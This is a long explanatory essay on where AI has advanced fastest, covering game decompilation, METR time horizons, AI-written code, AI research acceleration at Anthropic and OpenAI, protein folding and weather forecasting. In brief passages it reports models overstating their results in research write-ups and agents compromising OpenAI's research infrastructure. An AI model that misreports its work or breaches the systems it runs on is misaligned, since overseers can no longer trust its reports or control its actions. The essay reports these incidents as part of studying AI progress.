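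The same approach works wherever someone can run an old program and a new one side by side. A bank replacing decades-old code can feed both versions the same transactions and compare the results. The approach doesn't work for new features, which make up a lot of programming, because there is no original to match.

### What happened to the hobbyists

The website decomp.dev announced on 15 October 2026 that it was shutting down. It had listed decompilation projects and tracked their progress. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that AI had broken the "community aspect" of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The site has since disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026).

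Encounter says AI can speed up decompilation significantly with guidance, human input and code review, but objects to how some people use it. Some copy a project that volunteers are still working on, have AI "finish" it and contribute nothing back. Others race to release a barely functional PC version of a game while volunteers are still decompiling it. The site showed each project's percentage of completed code to keep volunteers motivated, and some people began spending tokens just to raise the percentage.

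Encounter adds in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) that decompilation was mainly research into how the original developers had made a game work. Someone who has AI produce a playable copy may learn nothing about that. The Fields medallists made almost the same complaint about theorems a month earlier.

Decompilation has therefore changed in every relevant sense. AI can do most of the work, many people use it, games are fully decompiled much faster, and an institution that organised the work has closed. These changes came within months of the models becoming good enough. But decompilation is a hobby, with no customers to reassure, no regulator and no payroll, so it could change faster than a software company can.

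### How long a task AI can do

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of AI capability in software generally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements had taken people eight hours or less, so fewer and fewer were hard enough for the best models to fail.

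The plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months. Three doublings from Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of nearly 39 hours by late 2026, but that extrapolates far beyond what the tasks could reliably measure. Kinniment and colleagues updated the plot in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Human completion times are a large source of uncertainty in METR's time horizons. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.5's horizon anywhere between about 2 and 11 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of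 the analysis, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could significantly raise a model's measured time horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning problems, which a company could deliberately train on.

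The 80% horizon has an odd property. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, the horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$, so METR (2026) warns that getting better at hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose a model has $h = 4$ hours and $\beta = 1$. Its 80% horizon is $4 \times 4^{-1} = 1$ hour. A new version is just as good at short tasks and better at long ones, which flattens the curve. If the new fit has $h = 5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the 80% horizon is

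$$5 \times 4^{-1/0.6} \approx 0.5 \text{ hours}$$

The 80% horizon has halved, although the model hasn't become worse at anything.

METR also explains that a horizon doesn't translate directly into faster work, because the speedup depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code by hand. Naam's comparison of benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's records suggests that these factors matter, and Naam adds that the gap between the two widened from June to October 2026.

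### Code that passes its tests

Part of that gap comes from how benchmarks score code. In August 2025 METR compared automatic tests with a reviewer's judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now a very old model, attempted them without seeing the tests.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text without cutting any characters in half. Emoji make this harder because a computer may store one emoji as several symbols. In one test, the input is a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, and the function must return the second character, the pizza. A function could pass 26 tests like this one without having any documentation.

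The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that the projects could *merge*, or add to the main version of the program, without substantial extra work. The table gives the share of attempts with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
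|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Wrong formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked, but weak evidence about the other problems. Only four attempts passed, so the percentages in the last column are very rough.

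METR estimated that fixing each attempt would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, so the failing ones must have needed about 48 minutes. Since people took 78 minutes to do these tasks from scratch, the agent's work had some value, but it saved time overall only if instructing the agent, waiting for it and reading its output took less than about half an hour. METR made these estimates with a finished human solution for comparison, so a developer without one would probably have needed longer.

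Both projects are large and have strict standards. A start-up building a quick prototype might have accepted some of the code. METR revisited the question in March 2026 with more recent agents and concluded that project maintainers would still reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so they don't measure a trend, but by then agents could clearly write some code that maintainers would merge.

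Code can match an answer key perfectly and still lack some of these qualities. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis reports that every function in the game now matches the original, but that a lot of the code still needs better names and documentation. Heumann's project had the opposite problem in its first month, when its code was readable but did the wrong thing.

Developers can automate checks for some of these qualities. Programs already flag bad formatting, and a company can train another model to grade documentation. METR thought the gap might close if AI judges could give useful scores on such messier goals. It is harder to score whether a design will still be easy to change in three years, because nobody will know until then.

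### Whether developers work faster

METR's best-known field experiment, published in July 2025, found that AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

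That result is now out of date. The developers used AI tools from early 2025, before agents could complete most tasks of that length, and they already knew their projects well, so AI could help them less. The result still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys of time savings.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that these models appear to speed developers up materially, but that the method had stopped working well by February 2026. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI makes a developer three times as fast on half of her tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If she leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show no effect.

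Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which saves time that records of individual tasks don't show. If a developer has three agents working on three tasks and all of them finish after two hours, the record for each task shows two hours, even though she has finished three tasks in the time one used to take.

In November 2026 METR tried a different design, in which everyone has AI but some people have a newer model. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

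This design removes much of the incentive to drop out, because nobody has to work without AI. It also measures what people produced in a fixed time, so running several agents at once doesn't distort the result. But it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The pilot also used only one task, reducing a running time, which is easy to measure. The speed-up for designing a program that customers will like could be much smaller.

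Nobody has yet shown how much the software industry's useful output has grown. Koebler reports that people have used AI to write mostly functional clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office, and says that opportunities are disappearing for software developers and small companies that sell subscriptions. These clones are evidence that software has become easy to copy. They are weaker evidence about new software, because the companies that made the originals had already decided what the programs should do.

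### When writing code is the easy part

Many programmers now spend more time deciding whether to trust code than writing it. Some people who run shared projects are happy to accept AI-written code but don't want it from strangers "who have put no effort into making sure the contributions are good", in the words of Encounter's statement. A stranger can produce a large change in an afternoon, which the maintainer then has to read.

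AI can help with review. Heumann's reviewing agent caught ordinary bugs, but it missed a more serious problem, which was that the design had drifted from the original. A better check solved that problem. Teams that can state what they want precisely enough for a machine to check should therefore gain the most. Many teams can't, because they find out what they want partly by building it.

Epoch AI's experience gives reasons to doubt some people's claim that AI has solved coding. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher describes asking Claude Code in February to rebuild a website for exploring an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. The agent quickly produced a working page with graphs, but many of the page's predictions differed widely from those of the real model, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. A visitor could have used the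 page without noticing that its numbers were wrong. The researcher gave AI about a 10% chance of matching the original website by the end of 2026, and even odds by late 2027.

Models have improved much since then. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but specifically "on verifiable tasks". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried models on Epoch AI's own work and they fell short, though not all of the tasks were programming. AI has nearly solved coding when the task is well specified and the result can be checked. But software engineering also includes working out what to build, and models still lag on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests.

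### Whether money explains coding's lead

AI companies may have made models good at coding first mainly because coding is valuable. Epoch AI compares it with writing. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs that pay roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives

$$1.7\text{m} \times \$133{,}000 \approx \$226\text{bn}, \qquad 0.35\text{m} \times \$70{,}000 \approx \$25\text{bn}$$

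so the wage bill for software engineers is about nine times as large. Most of the difference comes from the number of jobs, since the pay is only about twice as high. Using medians instead of averages makes the totals approximate, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

Better coding models speed up AI companies' own research, and the programmers these companies employ can try a new model on real work the day it is ready and see where it fails. A company that wanted to train a model for accountants would have to hire accountants to test it this way.

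*How to game the METR plot* argues that the plot measures exactly what AI companies are focusing on, and notes that OpenAI has openly targeted the kinds of task that METR uses. Rapid growth in time horizons may therefore partly reflect where AI companies spent their money.

The size of the wage bill can't fully explain the investment in coding, though. American managers outnumber software engineers and are also well paid, and most of their work passes through email, documents and meetings, so on wages alone management should have been at least as attractive a target. But a company that trained a model to manage would struggle to score its attempts, as Andon Labs' café shows. Having good ways to check code is probably part of the reason that investment in coding paid off, and early success then attracted more investment. If so, the two explanations are compatible, and nobody can tell from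 software alone how much each contributed.

Decompilation offers a small test of whether investment explains AI's uneven progress in programming. Hobbyists rebuilding old games are not an important market for AI companies, yet agents became extremely good at this work. The pass-or-fail check made a large difference even with models that companies had already trained heavily on code. Investment seems to explain models' general ability to program better than it explains why they do so much better at some programming tasks than at others.

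### Use and jobs

Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than most people. In Anthropic's first Economic Index, published in February 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of conversations with Claude, although only about 3% of US workers had such jobs. Office and administrative jobs employed 12% of workers but accounted for 8% of conversations. In the January 2026 edition, computer and mathematical tasks still made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of the use by businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude.

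These shares exaggerate programming's lead, because Claude is especially popular with programmers. They are also shares of conversations, so an hour-long session in which an agent rewrites a program counts the same as a request to polish an email. Still, the gap between computing and office work is probably too large for Claude's popularity with programmers to explain all of it.

The effect on jobs is harder to establish. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between its late-2022 peak and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better. One would expect this pattern if AI does the small, well-specified tasks that companies used to give to junior developers.

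But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, many software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law that year made them deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly address this by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a shock that hits the whole firm equally can't produce their result. They also find a similar pattern when they leave out technology companies. But a firm that cuts costs may still stop hiring junior programmers first, which would look like an effect of AI in this comparison.

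The timing also raises doubts about how much of the early decline AI caused. Exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT came out, and fixing simple bugs, which AI could do in 2023, is a small part of even a junior programmer's job. Employers may have cut hiring because they expected better AI, but that would be an effect of their expectations rather than of what AI could do. A further fall in jobs after late 2025, when agents became able to do several hours' work at a time, would be stronger evidence that AI's abilities were causing the decline, particularly if the fall were largest at the companies that use agents most.

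## Research on AI itself

People who build AI models do a lot of ordinary software engineering. They write training code, find out why training runs crash, and make the finished model answer faster. They also choose which ideas are worth testing and decide whether an experiment shows what it seems to show. AI research includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, and AI companies have strong reasons to automate both. AI research is therefore a fairer test of the premise about checking than a comparison between, say, programming and management, which also differ in their records and in how much AI companies have invested in them.

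*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) uses a program called AutoResearch as an example of AI research that is easy to automate. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for at most five minutes and tries to lower a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The agent has few things to change and gets a quick, automatic score. Someone trying to explain why a training method works has none of these advantages. A computer can often check the individual calculations, but other researchers may take years to find out whether the explanation was useful.

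### More than sixty research tasks

The O\*NET database lists only 15 tasks for computer research scientists. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks, grouped into six phases. Good work is much easier to tell from bad in some phases than in others.

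| Phase | Work | How people can tell whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Slowly, and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have gone |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | By running the experiment, which may be expensive |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mostly with automatic tests |
| Run | Training runs, hardware and the service that customers use | Quickly, because most failures show up in the logs |
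| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside research | Partly by redoing calculations, but judging the conclusions takes an expert |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | By asking readers, who may disagree |

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person does most of the work and AI speeds up parts of it. At 3, AI does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

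An average of these ratings would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI split a task whenever it expected AI to take over the parts at very different times, so the number of tasks at each level depends partly on how it divided the work. Some of the tasks might also be unnecessary for AI. People write memos to tell colleagues what they found, for example, but AI systems may have other ways to share results.

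In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used these phases to sort the text that coding agents produced for its researchers. The amount of text grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the text.

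This is what the premise about checking predicts, but counting text makes planning look less important than it is. An agent may write 100,000 tokens of code to carry out a decision that takes 20 tokens to write down. Counting decisions has a different problem, because a simple count gives the choice of a minor setting as much weight as the choice of which model to train next. This matters when interpreting Anthropic's claim, reported by The Decoder, that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

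### What agents finish without help

In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents thus had a higher estimated success rate on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

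These rates come from real work that researchers chose to hand over to agents, not from a random sample. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it did the same in November, it left out much of the work that is hardest to check. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

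Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Differences in how easy the work is to check don't explain this gap very well, because serving code is easy to test in some ways. A program can check that a faster version gives the same answers as the slower one, and can time both.

Those tests may be less useful than they look, since code that works on one machine can still fail on thousands of chips with unpredictable traffic. Records may also help with monitoring, which largely means recognising known kinds of trouble in detailed logs, because a company has logs from all its earlier runs. Or monitoring may just be easier. If 70% of training runs had no serious problem, an agent that always reported that all was well would be right 70% of the time, while an agent that wrote no code would never succeed at a coding task. To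 isolate the effect of checking, OpenAI would have to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty.

Researchers' heavy use of agents is much less in doubt. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 according to the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for help with failed experiments, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

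### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

All this activity would matter little if it didn't make models improve faster. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to find out whether it does. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

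METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

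The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and a fifth of the extra speed has other causes, it would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI then multiplied the rate by

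$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.67$$

which cuts the time needed for a given amount of progress by 40%. If the steps of research follow one another, as the speed-up formula assumes, AI must be helping with steps that used to take at least 40% of the time. Yet METR also found that AI can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". AI seems to have sped up the field a great deal while people still do the most important work.

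A faster rise in model quality is a change in the output of AI research. Nobody has yet shown such a change in output for the software industry as a whole. But the index is made up of benchmarks, so it mostly measures abilities that are easy to check, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about the split.

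There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the team wasn't just confirming what it already believed. The estimate is also close to Anthropic's own. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible. METR examined both versions for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

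### Tests of open-ended research

AI does much worse when it has to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They also already knew about the human method, so their scores aren't good evidence that they could have invented it.

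This result doesn't fit well with a simple version of Wei's law, because a program can score a training method automatically by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance. But each score requires a training run, which takes a lot of computation. AutoResearch avoids this problem by keeping its runs to five minutes, which limits it to ideas that work on a very small scale.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers so that agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and a separate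 computing budget. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it.

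Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Experiments at the NeurIPS conference suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepts. But the agents requested dozens of reviews from other AI systems during the projects, and none recommended acceptance, which supports the graders' verdict.

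Those reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later found, so the agents had a fairly good check on their work. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. They lacked the ability to decide what to do after a failure. Developers may be able to train that ability, but they would probably need to score whole projects, which takes much longer than scoring single answers.

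A rejection also doesn't show how close an agent came to succeeding. Twelve models released over three years tried to reproduce the same published experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but models had been meeting more of the experiment's 14 requirements since GPT-3.5. The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1, which could likewise be part of a steady rise. Kinniment and colleagues saw models' designs for new tests of AI improve within a year.

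Partial progress on original research will be harder to measure and reward than partial progress on reproducing a published experiment. People can list the requirements for a reproduction because they know what the finished version looks like, but such a list is much harder to write for a question nobody has answered.

### Whether computing power sets the limit

Some people expect computing power to limit how much AI can speed up AI research, because even a perfect AI researcher would need chips to test its ideas. The experiments that matter most are large training runs, and a company can run only as many as its chips allow. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

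Researchers' time is a limit too. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers what happens if coding gets faster and the rest of the work doesn't. By the speed-up formula, a researcher who spends half her day coding and half deciding what to test could complete at most twice as many projects. If she produces far more than twice as much code, a lot of it is probably for ideas she wouldn't have thought worth trying before.

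AI can help researchers do more with the same chips by making training code faster or by catching a failing run before a week is wasted. Choosing better experiments could save even more computing time, but it takes the kind of judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

METR's findings count against the strictest version of the argument about chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, so the company must have found ways to make more progress with the computing power it had. This doesn't show what would happen if computing power stopped growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

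Companies may also choose to slow down. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But restricting one model may not slow overall research much. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that computing power to other models.

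### How faster AI research could change the order

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Even a much smaller acceleration would shorten the time between AI changing the early fields and the late ones. Suppose that, without this acceleration, AI would master one field's work in two years and another's in eight. If AI improved twice as fast at everything, it would master the first in one year and the second in four, so the gap would shrink from six years to three.

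Faster AI research could also change the order in which fields are affected, because it doesn't shorten clinical trials or the time it takes to change a law. For example, a field whose work is hard to check but needs little approval could overtake one whose work is easier to check but needs years of trials.

| | Until AI can do the work | Trials and approval | Total at the old pace | Total if AI improves twice as fast |
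|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 8 years | 1 year | 9 years | 5 years |
| Field B | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 6.5 years |

Field B changes first if AI improves at the old pace, but field A changes first if it improves twice as fast. As AI improves faster, the order in which fields change depends less on checks and records and more on institutions.

This assumes that AI improves equally fast at everything, but METR found a doubling only for well-specified tasks. If AI improves twice as fast at easily checked work and no faster at anything else, the gap between early and late fields grows. In the example, AI would master the first field in one year instead of two and the second still in eight, so the gap would grow from six years to seven.

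A lot therefore depends on what researchers discover with AI's help. Better ways to train models on well-specified tasks would mostly help the fields that are already ahead. A method that let models learn a job by doing it, or learn from results that take months to arrive, would most help the fields that AI is otherwise likely to change later. Agents don't yet seem able to invent such a method on their own, but they take over much of the engineering, which gives people more time to look for one.

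## Biology, chemistry, weather and medicine

An AI researcher can often test an idea in minutes by running a program. In the natural sciences and medicine, how long a test takes depends on what researchers can check the result against.

| Check | Example | Time for one check | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An archive of past measurements | Predicting a protein's shape | Seconds | Whether new cases resemble the archive |
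| A simulator | Predicting whether a crystal is stable | Minutes to days | Whether anyone can make the crystal |
| A laboratory | Testing whether a molecule binds to a protein | Hours to months | Whether the molecule works in a living body |
| People | Testing whether a drug helps patients | Years | Whether it helps patients unlike those in the trial |

Checking predictions against an archive is quick only because people have already done the slow work of filling it. AI's two clearest early successes in science, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, both relied on archives that scientists had spent decades building for other reasons.

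### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have worked out about 130,000 different structures and put them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Replacing them at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion.

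Pushmeet Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science programme, thinks protein folding was well suited to AI because it had a vast range of possible structures to search, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of training data (Kohli 2026, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*). Researchers also had an unusually fair test in CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

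The first version of AlphaFold won the 2018 CASP contest for predicting protein structures, but it wasn't accurate enough to be useful to scientists. DeepMind redesigned it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of experiments. The company has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold makes one kind of prediction, which many biologists happened to need, but it can't choose a research question or plan an experiment.

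Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold became available, but changed how they worked. Turning X-ray measurements into a structure is easier with a similar structure as a starting point, and AlphaFold can supply one where no experiment has. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, among proteins with no similar solved structure, the chance that researchers used a starting point rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study period, researchers were using one from AlphaFold for more than half of these structures.

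This may not be the most efficient use of AlphaFold. Hill and Stein point out that many structural biologists have permanent jobs and may prefer to keep doing what they trained for. Others may not trust the predictions yet.

To measure the effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein took about 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little to what biologists knew about that 8% and a great deal about the others, so comparing the two groups helps separate AlphaFold's effect from general trends. Suppose biologists used to publish 1,000 papers a year on each group, and now publish 1,100 on the proteins with known structures and 1,320 on the others. The relative increase is

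$$\frac{1{,}320/1{,}000}{1{,}100/1{,}000} = 1.2$$

or 20%. The real increase was 16% to 25%, and larger towards the end of the period.

That is good evidence that a missing structure had been a bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that biologists now discover more in total, because the ratio would also be 1.2 if papers on the known proteins fell to 900 and papers on the others rose to 1,080.

Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more impressive finding from the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, that scientists who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. DeepMind supported the analysis, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of it. The finding is compatible with a flat total if the scientists who adopted AlphaFold were already the most productive, and research cited by Hill and Stein found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely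 to adopt it. The Innovation Growth Lab also links AlphaFold 2 to only 2.5% more publications for researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have decades of records and can test their forecasts every day. *GenCast* (2023) describes a Google DeepMind system that learned from records for 1979 to 2018. The records are a *reanalysis*, a best estimate of past weather at every point on a global grid, which scientists produce by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Forty years contain about 29,000 twelve-hour intervals, and the weather that followed each one is known.

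GenCast predicts the weather 12 hours ahead from the weather now and 12 hours ago. It starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere. Repeating the prediction 30 times, each time from the latest result, gives a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and the spread among many forecasts shows how uncertain the weather is.

Training took 32 chips five days, according to CSIRO's *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts*, and one forecast takes a single chip eight minutes. Training therefore used as much chip time as

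$$\frac{32 \times 5 \times 24 \times 60}{8} = 28{,}800$$

forecasts. A weather service that ran 50 forecasts twice a day would reach that number in about nine and a half months.

Weather services now run their own AI systems every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model many meteorologists consider the best in the world, began issuing AI forecasts in February 2025. That July, it added a set of 51 slightly different AI forecasts, which runs alongside its physics-based set (ECMWF, 2025). A second version, which also forecasts waves and snow cover, went live in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

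ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, the AI system gives up to an extra day of warning. The physics-based model had also just received its largest improvement in more than a decade, from upgrades at the end of 2024.

ECMWF still needs its physics-based model. That model uses grid squares 9 kilometres across, while the AI system's are about 31 kilometres across, too coarse for much local weather. AI now does much of the prediction. However, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that AI systems still depend on physics-based models for most of their training records and for turning scattered measurements into the complete picture of current conditions from which each forecast starts.

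In the United States, NOAA, the national weather agency, also runs AI forecasts, along with a hybrid set that combines AI and physics. One 16-day AI forecast uses 0.3% of the computing that the agency's standard model needs, according to TechSpot. That figure excludes training, which is done only once. Even if training doubled the total, as it would for GenCast after nine and a half months of the use described above, the AI forecast would need about 0.6% of the standard model's computing.

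### Forecasting hurricanes

A hurricane forecast is a harder test of whether people will rely on AI, because mistakes can kill. The US National Hurricane Center checks its own forecasts after every season. In Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), *Forecast Verification Report*, it measures skill by comparing a forecast's error, $e_f$, with the error $e_b$ of a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and how this one is moving:

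$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

The centre's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would be in 48 hours had a skill of 72% in 2025, meaning that if the baseline was wrong by 100 miles, the official forecast was typically wrong by about 28.

The centre first used these AI models in live forecasting in the 2025 season. According to the National Weather Service, it tested them with its partners before relying on them for any decisions. Google DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts at predicting a storm's path 12 to 72 hours ahead. It was the only model in the comparison to do so, although it wasn't available for the first two storms.

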